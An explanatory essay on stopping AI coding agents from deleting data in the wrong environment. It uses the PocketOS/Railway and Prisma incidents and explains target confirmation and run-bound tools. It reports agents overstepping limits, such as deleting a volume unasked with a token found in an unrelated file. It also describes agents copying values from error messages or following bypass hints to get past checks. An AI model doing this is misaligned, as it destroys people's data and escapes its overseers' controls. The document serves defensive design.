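# Keeping AI agents' destructive operations on the right target: confirmation, fixed targets and fixed run construction

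## How a destructive call reaches the wrong environment

Software teams increasingly let AI agents run commands on the machines and cloud accounts that hold their products, and some of those commands delete things. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next call. A tool is a function that the agent can call by giving its name and arguments, such as one that reads a file, queries a database or runs a shell command. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, passes the tool calls on and returns the results.

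The orchestrator sets up each run. It determines what the agent works on, which tools and credentials it has, and which checks apply. In a large installation, the orchestrator is a program that starts many runs. When one developer opens a coding assistant on a laptop, the developer's own settings, often chosen without much thought, do the same job.

Most software products exist in several copies, called environments. Developers try out changes in development and rehearse releases in staging, while customers use production. Environments are kept separate so that an action in one does not affect another, as Abdelwahab writes for the cloud host Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But a rehearsal is only useful if staging resembles production, so the two usually have the same tables with the same names. A delete command written for the staging database will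 therefore also run on the production database.

A destructive operation deletes or overwrites state that nobody can easily restore. Whether a command is destructive therefore depends on its target, the particular resource in a particular environment that it acts on. If a command empties a table of test users, someone can rebuild it in a few seconds, but the same command run on the table of real users may end a business.

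Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that AI agents create 60% of the new databases at Supabase, a database host. The figure doesn't measure how often accidents happen, but it suggests that agents now often hold working database credentials.

### What a delete call contains

In April 2026 an agent sent Railway a request to run `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`, with an access token. A volume is a piece of disk storage, and this one held a company's production database.

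Any such call has four parts. The operation is `volumeDelete`, the object is the volume with that identifier, and the authority is the token, which shows that the sender may make the request. The fourth part, the environment, has no field in the request. It depends on which volume the identifier belongs to, and a reader can't tell the environment from a string of hexadecimal digits. If the agent took the volume for a staging volume, the request didn't include that assumption, so Railway's servers couldn't check it.

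The target of a call can come from four places.

The simplest way for a destructive call to reach the wrong environment is through an argument, as with the volume identifier above. People make this mistake too. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer reported in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a database service could not start because two volumes were attached at the same path. The customer removed one with the same `volumeDelete` call, but it was the one with the production data. The post does not mention an agent. The volume had a readable name, but the call takes the identifier.

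A target can also come from a default or an inherited setting that the caller never types. Many projects keep their settings in a file named `.env`, which commands read silently. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, cites a case in which a request about one field in a database schema ended with 87 dropped tables because the `.env` file pointed at production. Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. That file set the target in the deletion reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

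A connection string is a single line of text that typically holds a server's address, the name of a database, a user name and a password. It specifies the object, environment and authority together, so someone who pastes the wrong string gets all three wrong, and the login still succeeds. On 13 July 2026, according to an entry in AI Incident Database's *Production database servers*, the engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's test suite and then a cleanup step. Because the project's setting for the test database held the address of the live one, the cleanup emptied the live `users` table and everything linked to it.

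Finally, a credential's permissions can determine the target. Some commands name no object and act on everything the credential can access. More often, the credential only limits which targets a call can affect. A call with a production identifier does harm only if its token works in production, so the April request would have failed with an error if its token had been confined to staging.

These sources overlap in practice. A connection string usually sits in a settings file, where a caller can inherit it, but it can also arrive as an argument. The sources are still worth separating, because a safeguard on one doesn't protect the others. For example, checking the database name in a tool's arguments does little good if the server address comes from a file that nobody checked.

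### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder described the incident on X, and the fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The harness was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains from the command line, and he says he had no idea it could do more. The agent then used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to post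 the `volumeDelete` call to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

The agent could run shell commands and use a token stored on the disk to perform any operation the token allowed, so it did not need a dedicated tool for deleting volumes. Railway offered a narrower set of predefined tools for agents, as Abdelwahab points out, but this agent called the general API instead.

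The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though accounts differ. Crane's post says it happened "yesterday afternoon", and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates that post to Saturday 25 April. Crane also mentions a Friday afternoon and places a Railway announcement of 23 April on the day before the deletion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", but he seems to confuse the date of the post with the date of the deletion.

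The more serious correction is that Railway recovered the database with all the customer's data, according to Abdelwahab's later account. Crane's first post had said that the call destroyed the production database and all its volume-level backups, that the newest copy he could restore was three months old, and that after more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He had grounds for saying the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had cascaded to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. He does not say which copy the restore used.

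Railway, as the host, had an interest in saying that it lost nothing, but Crane confirmed the recovery himself, even though he had been attacking Railway in public and had good reason to contradict it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his message. The claim of permanent loss should therefore be dropped, although it still appears in places such as the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

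Recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and PocketOS ran on the three-month-old copy in the meantime. Customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Deleting the volume through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident.

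Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists project tokens that are limited to a single environment, so Crane was wrong about environments. He seems closer to right about operations, because apart from a sign-in scheme for third-party apps, no token type on Abdelwahab's list separates managing domains from deleting volumes. Both agree that the page for creating tokens did not make the difference clear. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," as quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

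The only direct evidence of what the agent thought it was deleting is the explanation it wrote when Crane asked. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments. Landymore notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own words. This caution is fair, because a model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation from the transcript, which may not match what led to the call. The explanation also doesn't establish whether the agent picked up the wrong volume's identifier or whether one identifier covered the same volume in staging and production, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab settles this.

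### The Prisma deletion, 28 July 2026

In the second case, a developer working on a personal website connected Claude Opus 5, in the "Ultracode" mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, directly to the site's live Supabase database, so the agent did not have to search for credentials. The developer allowed it to read the code repository, run commands and fix problems with the site's content and database schema (the structure of its tables). The most detailed account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), is in Russian.

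The project used Prisma, a toolkit for managing a database from program code. Prisma records each change to the schema as a migration, a file of database commands, and keeps the migrations in order in a folder. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a harmless-sounding command that compares two versions of a schema and reports the difference.

To work out the schema that a folder of migrations produces, older versions of Prisma replay all the migrations in a scratch database, called the "shadow" database. Madden, writing for Prisma, explains that Prisma empties this database at the start of every run without asking, since a scratch database has nothing in it to lose. Prisma normally creates and removes the database automatically, but many hosting companies don't permit that, so the user has to supply an address by hand. The agent supplied the production database's address in the option `--shadow-database-url`.

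As it does with shadow databases, Prisma dropped all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from the migrations folder, which was out of date. Antipov says the losses included almost 130 records of tools (the site's main content), 21 comparison set-ups, and the users, reviews and likes. `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` did not come back even as empty tables, because the old migrations had never included them. Some minutes later, the agent interrupted its routine progress reports to write that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then told the developer that the database was gone and that it was at fault.

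The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. The date of 28 July comes from AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*; one report collected there puts the event in early August, which cannot be right, since Antipov's article appeared on 30 July. All the accounts go back to a single Reddit post by the developer, including *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), which the security company Secure.com published and which gives the same figures. Their agreement is therefore no independent confirmation. The mechanism at least is beyond doubt, because Madden describes the shadow database as a hazard of his own company's earlier design. (He has a successor to promote: Prisma 8 does without one.)

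Prisma had already tried to protect its users from agents. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that the command-line program would detect popular AI agents and refuse to let them run `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes a database, unless the user gave explicit permission. The command in the July incident was `migrate diff`. No account gives the developer's version of Prisma, so it is unclear whether the guard was installed. Either way, a list of dangerous commands is weak protection when a comparison command like `migrate diff` can empty a database if one argument is wrong.

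Laid side by side, the two calls have little in common except the result.

| Part of the call | PocketOS | Prisma |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete a volume | Compare schemas, after wiping the scratch database |
| Object | One volume, by identifier | Every table at the address supplied |
| Environment | Absent from the call | Implied by the address |
| Authority | A broad token from an unrelated file | Production access granted by the developer |

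### Mistaken targets and unauthorised targets

A target is mistaken when the caller believes it is acting on a different one. If the caller knows which target it is acting on but its task did not cover that target, the target is unauthorised. When the caller is a language model, "believes" and "knows" are shorthand for its plan and its other steps fitting one target rather than another.

One way to tell a mistaken target from a deliberate one is to consider what the agent would do if a correct label, "this is the live customer database", appeared just before the call. An agent with a mistaken target would stop, while one that had decided the live database was in the way would continue. A check that compares the caller's stated target with the real one can catch the mistake, but an agent that knowingly targets production can state the name correctly and pass.

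The Lemos deletion is a clear case of a mistaken target. The task involved local test data and the cleanup was routine for tests, but the project's settings contained a wrong address before the agent started work.

The Prisma case mostly belongs with it. The developer had granted access to production and asked for repairs there, so the agent was allowed to work on that database, but not to empty it. The agent may have mistaken the address for a disposable database's, as Antipov tells it. Or it may have known that the address was production's but not that Prisma wipes whatever database is given in that field. In that case, the label from the thought experiment might not have stopped it unless the label also mentioned the wipe. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

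The PocketOS incident was only partly a wrong-environment error. If the agent's explanation is accurate, it mistook a production volume for a staging one. But its task did not include deleting a staging volume either, and Crane had not issued the token for that purpose. A perfect check on the environment would have saved the production data, but it would not have stopped the agent from deleting staging volumes on its own initiative with that token.

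### Where the safeguard could sit

People who have drawn lessons from these cases put the safeguard in five different places, and several of them want more than one.

- In the tool, as a check on a target that the caller has to name. Crane asks for something close to this when he suggests that whoever deletes a volume should first have to type its name.
- In the design of the tool and of the run, so that the caller has no dangerous choice to make. This is Madden's position. Prisma 8 has no reset command and no field for a shadow database, and an orchestrator can apply the same thinking to a whole run by fixing the target before the agent starts.
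- With a person, who approves the exact action. Alexey Grigorev, the owner of the infrastructure in the Terraform case, now reviews every plan himself, and Crane wants confirmation by text message or email, which an agent could not complete alone.
- In the credentials and the storage, so that a misdirected call either fails or can be undone. Abdelwahab argues for tokens whose scope matches the task and for an undo path behind every deletion.
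- In the agent's own judgement, which developers can improve with better models and better instructions. Railway publishes "skills", instruction files that explain to an agent what an environment is and what to check before it deploys. Crane's objection is that his agent already had written rules against destructive actions, and that such rules advise a model without constraining it. The rule he quotes, as it happens, was about `git`, the program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention storage volumes.

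## Making the caller name the target and checking the name

The `volumeDelete` request in the PocketOS incident had no field for the environment. Target confirmation adds one. The caller has to state which target it expects, and the tool checks which target the call would actually affect and refuses if the two differ.

The agent only has to write down which target it assumes it is acting on, and ordinary code checks that assumption. The agent doesn't need to suspect a mistake or have better judgement than it already has. When the target is mistaken, this assumption is what is wrong, so checking it exposes the error.

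The check also comes after everything that could have changed the target. Whether the error comes from a wrong argument, an inherited setting, a pasted connection string or an over-broad credential, the tool reads the identity of the actual resource, so whoever builds the tool doesn't have to predict the error. If the check runs in the service that performs the deletion rather than in a program on the developer's laptop, an agent can't avoid it by sending the request with `curl`.

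The check also adds little work. An agent with a task in production only has to write `production` to keep working there, whereas removing its production credentials would stop it. The thousandth call gets the same comparison as the first, without a person having to stay alert to approve each one.

### How the check works

1. The call has a required argument for the expected target, with no default. A default would give the same answer for every caller, including one that had never considered the question.
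2. The tool resolves the target just as the operation itself would, following settings, links and aliases until it holds the actual resource.
3. It reads the identity of that resource from the resource, or from the host's record of it, and not from the text of the request.
4. It compares the identity with the expected value. A missing or unreadable identity counts as a mismatch.
5. If they don't match, it refuses before it changes anything.
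6. If they match, it performs the operation on the resource it already holds, without looking the target up again.

Here is the same thing in pseudocode, for a tool that empties a database table:

```
empty_table(table, expected_env):        # expected_env has no default
    db = connect(settings.DATABASE_URL)
    begin a transaction on db
    actual_env = read the environment label stored in db
    if actual_env is missing or actual_env != expected_env:
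        roll back and refuse
    delete every row of table, using db
    commit
```

Suppose an agent calls `empty_table("users", expected_env="staging")` to clear out test users. If `DATABASE_URL` points to the staging database, the label is `staging` and the tool deletes the rows. If someone has left the production address in the settings, the label is `production` and the tool refuses the same call, leaving the table unchanged. Without `expected_env`, the call would give the tool no way to detect that production was the wrong target.

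Steps 2 and 3 matter because the text of a command is a poor guide to what the command will affect. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a guide to handling commands written by AI assistants, gives an example from the Unix command line, where `~` stands for the user's home directory. The shell does not expand the tilde in an argument such as `--output-dir=~/projects/site/content`, so a program may create a folder literally named `~`. Later, someone tidying up proposes `rm -rf ~` to remove that folder. The shell does expand the tilde in that position, so the command deletes the home directory.

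The article includes a check for file deletions, which takes a path and a project folder and permits the deletion only if the path lies inside the folder. The article acknowledges that earlier versions got several details wrong. A check that doesn't follow symbolic links (entries that redirect to another location) approves a link inside the project even if it leads elsewhere on the disk. A check that only compares the beginnings of names accepts `/project-backup` as part of `/project`. The project folder needs checking as well, because a caller who passes the whole disk as the "project" will get approval for nearly everything. Any form of target confirmation fails in the same way if it compares the target against `*` or "any environment", because every target matches.

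Step 6 matters because another process can replace a folder in the path with a link after the tool checks the path but before it deletes anything, so the tool may delete something it never checked. On Unix-like systems, a program can prevent this by opening each folder in the path in turn, refusing links, and then deleting the last name relative to the folder it holds open. This takes some work, and most scripting languages don't offer the necessary system calls, so *The blast radius principle* recommends calling the simpler version a preflight and not a guarantee.

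Databases make this easier because the tool can read the label and delete the rows over one connection. But a tool has the same gap if it reads the label and then starts a second program that loads the settings file again.

### Where the expected value comes from

A comparison reveals an error only if the error affects just one of the two values. The actual value depends on whatever selected the target. If the expected value depends on the same thing, an error there will make both values wrong in the same way, and the call will pass.

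Amazon's storage service S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, and a request can state which account should own the bucket. AWS's *Missing S3 bucket owner condition* describes a rule for scanning program code for requests that leave this out. In its compliant example, the program takes both the bucket's name and the expected owner from the same incoming message. If whatever wrote the message picked the wrong bucket and then looked up that bucket's owner, the ownership check will still pass. The check can catch that error only if the expected owner comes from somewhere else, such as a constant in the program. A scanner can detect that the expected owner is present, but it can't easily detect whether the value came from an independent source.

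An agent can lose this independence in two ways, both of which look like diligence. If the tool refuses a call with the message "expected staging, found production", the agent may change the argument to `production` and try again. Or it may query the label before the call and pass on whatever it finds. Reading the label does give the agent a chance to notice that the target is wrong, but then the agent's judgement has caught the error and the comparison adds nothing.

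Leaving the actual value out of the error message gives limited protection, because most projects have only two or three environments and an agent that has just failed with `staging` can guess the next candidate. I think it is more important that a mismatch blocks that operation for the rest of the run, or until a person has looked at it.

Even if the agent's assumption is independent, the check doesn't stop it from acting on an unauthorised target, because the agent can truthfully write `expected_env="production"`. To catch this, the expected value has to come from the task or from the run record, which the orchestrator writes when it sets up the run. The check then compares the real target with the assigned one, regardless of what the agent assumes.

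Suppose that out of 1,000 destructive calls, 960 go to the right target, 30 to a mistaken one and 10 to an unauthorised one.

| Source of the expected value (invented figures) | Mistaken calls stopped | Unauthorised calls stopped | Harmful calls that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own assumption, every time | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| The agent's assumption in 10 of the mistaken calls, copied in the other 20 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 30 |
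| Copied from the resource or an error message, every time | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 40 |
| The run record | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

If there are *m* mistaken and *u* unauthorised calls, and the agent copies the expected value in a share *c* of the mistaken ones, then *cm* + *u* harmful calls run. With *m* = 30 and *u* = 10, 10 harmful calls run if *c* = 0. If *c* = 1, 40 run, as many as with no check.

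The zero in the bottom row holds only if the run record is correct and specific enough. If 4 of the 10 unauthorised calls delete something in staging that the task never mentioned, a record that contains only `staging` lets those 4 through, while one that lists the exact table or volume stops them. If the record is wrong, the tool will refuse legitimate calls and may approve harmful ones.

### Five existing checks

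Several widely used tools already compare the expected target with the actual one. They were designed for people and ordinary programs, not agents, and they compare quite different things.

| Tool | Identity compared | Who supplies the expected value | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby on Rails | Environment label stored in the database | The caller, through its environment setting | The label travels with copied data |
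| Terraform's AWS provider | Account that the credentials belong to | The author of the configuration | Staging and production share an account |
| Amazon S3 | Account that owns the bucket | The caller, in each request | Wrong bucket, right account |
| Kubernetes | Unique identifier of one object | The caller, in each deletion | The caller read the identifier from the wrong object |
| GitHub | Name of the repository | The person deleting it | The page displays the name to type |

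Rails, a web application framework, comes closest to the pseudocode above. According to the software consultancy BigBinary, customers of the hosting company Heroku would download their production settings to their own machines to investigate a problem, then run a command that wiped the production database. This happened often enough that Richard Schneeman of Heroku proposed a safeguard. Since version 5, Rails has stored the environment's name in a small table inside the database, `ar_internal_metadata`, whenever someone migrates the database.

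Before running a destructive command, Rails checks this label against a list of protected environments. If the label is on the list, Rails refuses to run the command, even if the caller knows that the database is production. Otherwise, it compares the label with the caller's current environment and refuses if they differ. Some developers disliked having an extra table in their databases, according to the forum post *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*. For this purpose, though, the label's main strength is that it is stored in the database, because when a connection string points to the wrong database, Rails reads that database's own label.

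But a label stored in a database is copied along with the data. makandra's *How to avoid ActiveRecord::EnvironmentMismatchError on "rails db:drop"* explains that if a developer loads a copy of the staging database into development, Rails refuses to drop it because the copy is still labelled `staging`. That refusal is only a nuisance, but rebuilding production from a staging copy would be worse. The live database would be labelled `staging` until someone relabelled or migrated it, and an agent expecting staging would pass both tests.

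A label can also be wrong from the start. *Merge pull request #30579* (Griffin, 2017) fixed two Rails commands that had been labelling test databases `development`.

The error messages are a further problem when the caller is an agent, because they include ways around the check. rdoc.info's *Exception* shows that the refusal for a protected database ends with the setting that turns the check off, `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1`. The mismatch message, which Ruby on Rails reproduces in its reference documentation, prints both environments and then the command `bin/rails db:environment:set`, which overwrites the label with the caller's own environment. The agent can therefore change the actual value to match its expectation instead of copying the actual value into its expectation.

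Madden argues that agents follow such hints because they are trying to make the command finish without an error. His evidence is the case of the 87 dropped tables, which doesn't show how often this happens. Still, leaving the bypass out of the message has no downside.

Terraform and S3 avoid relying on a label that travels with the data by comparing account numbers, which AWS keeps and no backup contains. An AWS account owns cloud resources and is billed for them, and many companies have separate accounts for testing and production. In *How can I verify which AWS account CDKTF/Terraform is targeting during plan?*, CodegeassBala asked on the forum of HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, how to prevent changes from landing in whichever account the developer happened to be logged in to. The answer was to set `allowed_account_ids`, which stops Terraform's AWS provider, the plug-in that connects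 it to AWS, from starting if the credentials belong to an account that isn't on the list. HashiCorp elsewhere describes this option as a way to prevent "potential destruction of a live environment".

The list and the credentials are usefully independent. Someone wrote the list in a configuration file in advance, while the credentials come from the machine, so a stray production login won't match a list written for staging. However, an agent that is allowed to edit the configuration can also edit the list. The check also doesn't catch errors within an account, such as a Terraform state file that lists the wrong resources.

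The forum answer also shows how to build a similar check by hand. It warns that Terraform may start planning some resources before making the comparison unless every resource depends on the account lookup.

Since September 2020, S3 has let callers include the expected bucket owner's account ID in a request, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 bucket owner condition helps to validate correct bucket ownership* (2020). S3 compares the ID with the bucket's actual owner before processing the request, which fails if they differ. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* gives the example of a fictional customer, Bea, who develops an application against a bucket in her test account and forgets to change the bucket's name before release. Her live application then writes production data into the test bucket, and every request succeeds. The requests would have failed if they had included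 her production account's ID.

The owner's number also protects against a stranger reusing the name of a bucket the company has deleted, because the owner no longer matches. It doesn't catch a colleague recreating the bucket in the same account, even though the contents may be completely different. AWS says the check covers only ownership. For a few operations, including creating and listing buckets, S3 ignores the parameter without an error, so a caller may wrongly assume that the owner was checked.

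When the owner doesn't match, S3 returns only "Access Denied", so an agent can't copy the real account number from the error. But the message looks just like a missing-permission error, and an agent might respond by searching for a stronger credential, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials didn't match.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can check the identity of a single object. Each object has a name, which a later object may reuse, and a unique identifier, the UID, that no successor shares. Kubernetes' *Preconditions* lists the UID among the conditions that a caller can attach to a deletion. If the object has a different UID, the server refuses and reports a conflict, according to Kubernetes' reference for deletion options. The server also leaves no gap between checking and deleting. It compares the UID early to fail fast and enforces it again at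 the actual deletion, according to a comment in a copy of the source code hosted by NetApp.

The condition is optional, and its usefulness depends on when the caller obtained the UID. Suppose an agent records a staging database's UID when creating it, and an hour later the agent's settings point to the production cluster, where an object has the same name. If the agent sends the recorded UID, it doesn't match the production object's UID and the deletion fails. If the agent instead looks up the UID just before deleting, it gets the production object's UID and the deletion goes ahead. The check then shows that nobody replaced the object between the lookup and the deletion, but not that it was the right object.

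GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories, makes people type a repository's name before they can delete it. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* says this is to verify that the person has the right one. Linux Handbook gives another reason, that typing takes time and makes people think again. The slowness may be what helps, because the page displays the text to type, and a person who has opened the wrong repository may notice the name while typing it. An agent working through the browser can copy the name from one part of the page to another without thought, and the copy will match even if the repository is the wrong one.

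### Prisma 8's marker

Madden claims that Prisma 8 prevents migrations on the wrong database without requiring anyone to name the target database. Every database stores a marker recording which schema version it matches, and every migration specifies the version it starts from. Madden writes that, as a result, Prisma 8 rejects a migration run with the wrong `.env` file or connection string before it changes anything.

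Prisma's documentation doesn't support this for the case that matters most. A Prisma 8 project describes its tables in a file called the contract, and the marker stores two hashes, or short fingerprints, computed from that file. According to Prisma's *contract.json and contract.d.ts*, one hash covers the layout, including tables, columns, keys and indexes, and the other covers "which database the contract targets". Prisma's documentation from the preview period, when the product was named Prisma Next, defines this as the target database and its family, meaning PostgreSQL as opposed to MongoDB. Neither hash covers a server address, a project or an environment.

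Staging and production therefore have identical hashes when they are at the same version, and the marker can't tell them apart.

Being at different versions doesn't reliably help either. According to Prisma's *Core concepts*, the command that applies migrations, `db migrate`, reads the marker and stops if the version appears nowhere in the project's migration history. Otherwise, it runs every migration on the path from that version to the newest one. Production usually runs an earlier version of the same project, so its version is in the history.

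Suppose that staging and production are both at version `1a76a3c` (the version numbers here come from the example in Prisma's *The migration graph*). An agent has written a migration that drops a column and intends to try it on staging, but `DATABASE_URL` holds the production address. `db migrate` reads `1a76a3c` from the production database, finds it in the history and drops the column in production. If production were still at the earlier version `4437973`, the command would first apply the migration that production had missed and then drop the column.

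The other checks in Prisma 8 would not catch this either. Prisma's *How migrations work* explains that each operation can include a test of the database's state, for example that a column does not exist before Prisma adds it. Such a test gives the same result on two databases with the same layout. Prisma also requires whoever writes a migration to confirm any data loss when planning it, but `db migrate` later runs the destructive operations without asking. The confirmation may be days old by then, and it covered the change, not the database that would receive it.

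The `--to` option of `db migrate` selects a schema version, but it could easily be mistaken for target confirmation. When a deployment script runs `db migrate --to prod`, `prod` is the name of a schema version stored as a file in the repository. The command migrates the database given with `--db`, or otherwise the one the configuration connects to, to that version. If the settings contain a staging address and the script doesn't pass `--db`, `--to prod` migrates the staging database.

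The marker is still useful because it stops a migration if the connection string leads to another project's Prisma 8 database, or to one that somebody changed with `db update` outside the migration history. Older versions of Prisma kept no such record. But a schema version becomes less useful for distinguishing staging from production as staging follows production more closely.

Prisma could close the gap by also recording an environment identity and making `db migrate` compare it with a required argument. It would be best for the hosting company to store that identity, because if it were in a table next to the marker, restored copies of the database would include it, just as they include the Rails label.

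### Trials with agents

The case for using target confirmation with agents rests mainly on how the check works, supported by its long use with people and ordinary programs. Neither Madden's article nor the documentation for these tools reports a controlled trial of agents doing the same tasks with and without it. BigBinary's account of the Heroku customers shows that people needed the Rails check, but it doesn't compare the number of wiped databases before and after Rails added it.

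A trial would not be hard to design. Experimenters could give agents routine cleanup tasks on disposable systems, plant a production address in the settings of some runs, and require an expected target in half of them. They would need to count deletions on the wrong database and refusals of legitimate calls, and record where each expected value came from. The check should stop most mistaken calls if agents mostly write the value from the task, but very few if they mostly copy it from the last error message.

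## Removing parameters that can redirect a call

Target binding removes the parameter that can send a call to the wrong target, whereas target confirmation keeps that parameter and adds another to check it. With target binding, the orchestrator fixes the target when it sets up the run. The agent's tool has no argument for choosing a different target, so the agent can't misdirect the call.

If someone has left the production address in a settings file, a tool with target confirmation refuses to clear the test users, and the agent has to handle the refusal. A tool bound to staging never reads the settings file, so the mistake has no effect and the tool clears the test users in staging as intended.

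Binding a tool to staging also stops an agent from knowingly targeting production, because the tool has no field for specifying production. This also helps when an outsider has manipulated the agent. The security guide *Secure tool calling* warns that agents build arguments partly from retrieved documents, and that untrusted text can silently widen a call's scope through a file path or an account identifier.

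Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* describes a shop's chat agent that can read the whole table of orders. If the agent's only tool runs any database query, a malicious customer can trick the agent into revealing other people's orders, and Google Cloud considers instructions to the agent insufficient protection. It recommends a narrow tool such as `lookup_active_order`, with the customer's identity set outside the agent's control. A customer may still persuade the agent to try to look up someone else's order, but the tool has no parameter for specifying another customer.

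### What can redirect a call

A redirecting parameter is any argument or setting that can move a call to another target. One command can have several. For example, Prisma 7's `db push` changes a database to fit the project's schema. According to *prisma db push*, an instruction file for agents on skills.sh, `--url` overrides the configured database address and `--config` loads a different configuration file. The command also has a `--force-reset` option, which wipes the database first.

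Most redirecting parameters belong to one of these eight kinds:

| Parameter | Example | How it moves a call |
|---|---|---|
| Connection string | `--url` in Prisma 7 | Replaces the server, database, user name and password together |
| Service address | `--endpoint-url` in Amazon's command-line program | Sends the same request to a different server, where the same names may exist |
| Account or project identifier | `project_id` in Supabase's tools | Selects another project at the same host |
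| Profile or context name | `--context` in Kubernetes | Selects a stored set of address and login |
| Configuration path | `--config` in Prisma 7 | Loads another file, with every setting in it |
| Working directory | The folder where a command starts | Changes which `.env` or Terraform state file the command finds |
| Credential handle | The name of a stored password | Logs in to whatever that password opens |
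| Inherited environment variable | `DATABASE_URL` | Supplies any of the others without appearing in the call |

(An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from whatever started it. The term has nothing to do with staging and production.)

The last four rows are easy to miss in a review, because a folder or a file path doesn't look like a target. The settings also override one another. Four settings with two possible values each give 16 combinations, and the reviewer has to know which setting takes precedence in each.

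Free text can also redirect a call. In MySQL, `DROP TABLE shop_live.users` can delete a table in the `shop_live` database even if the tool is connected to a different database on the same server, so a tool that accepts any SQL statement can still be redirected. A shell command can contain all eight kinds of redirecting parameter, so removing `database_url` from a tool achieves little if the tool still passes free text to a command line.

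### A tool definition before and after

Here is an invented but typical tool in its open form:

```
tool: manage_database
    operation:     text   # reset, migrate, seed, ...
    database_url:  text   # server, database, user name, password
    options:       map    # added to the command line as given
    (the tool ignores any other argument)
```

And here is a closed form for an agent that needs to clear test data:

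```
tool: clear_test_tables
    run_id:        text   # issued when the run was set up
    (the tool refuses any other argument)
```

The server that provides the tool does the rest:

```
clear_test_tables(run_id):
    run = look up run_id in the run records
    if run is missing, finished or from another session:
        refuse
    db = connect(run.database, run.credential)   # no local settings
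    delete every row of the tables in run.test_tables
    return "cleared test tables in " + run.environment
```

The tool's name now specifies the operation, replacing the `operation` parameter. An agent that needs to run migrations gets a separate migration tool that doesn't include `reset`.

The call no longer takes a `database_url` parameter, and the server gets the database and the login from the run record. The agent never sees the password, so it can't paste it into another command later.

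`options` was the least restricted parameter, because a caller could put `--config` or `--force-reset` in it. If one option has a legitimate use, such as limiting the number of rows, it can become a separate argument with a fixed range. Google's *Tools*, the reference for tool definitions in its database server, includes settings for this, such as a list of allowed values and a minimum and maximum for numbers.

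An agent could also get the new `run_id` parameter wrong. If the server accepted any valid identifier, an agent could send another run's identifier and reach that run's database, so `run_id` could redirect a call just as the old parameter could. The server therefore checks that the run belongs to the session making the call. It would be tidier for the harness to attach the identifier itself, so that the agent sees a tool with no arguments.

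The final line returns the environment's name because binding controls which environment a call acts on but doesn't correct an agent's mistaken assumption about it. An agent that assumes it has cleaned up production will tell its user so unless the result shows otherwise.

### Refusing arguments instead of ignoring them

A model may still send a parameter that has been deleted from a tool's definition, perhaps because the parameter appears in similar tools. Suppose the orchestrator has bound a run to production for a repair, and the agent calls a deletion tool with an extra `database_url` that points to staging. If the tool ignores the extra argument, it deletes data in production while the transcript shows a call addressed to staging. The argument is evidence that the agent was targeting staging, so a tool that refuses the call can catch the mismatch before deleting anything. This gives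 some of the benefit of target confirmation without a separate confirmation step.

Ignoring an argument is worse when the caller meant it as a precaution. An agent may add `dry_run: true` to preview a deletion, but a tool that ignores arguments it doesn't support will carry out the deletion. S3 has a milder version of this problem, because a few of its operations ignore the expected bucket owner.

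Tool authors can easily leave a tool open to unlisted arguments without meaning to. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which uses JSON Schema to describe each tool's arguments. JSON Schema permits unlisted arguments unless the author adds `additionalProperties: false`.

*Secure tool calling* recommends refusing any parameter that is missing from the schema or falls outside the task, "rather than guess". It also recommends checking the values separately, since an account number can have the right format but belong to the wrong account. The guide notes that strict schemas can block legitimate variation, for example after a tool has changed, and advises teams to track wrong refusals and adjust the schema without dropping the check. An agent should handle such a refusal better than an old script would, because it can read the error and send a corrected call.

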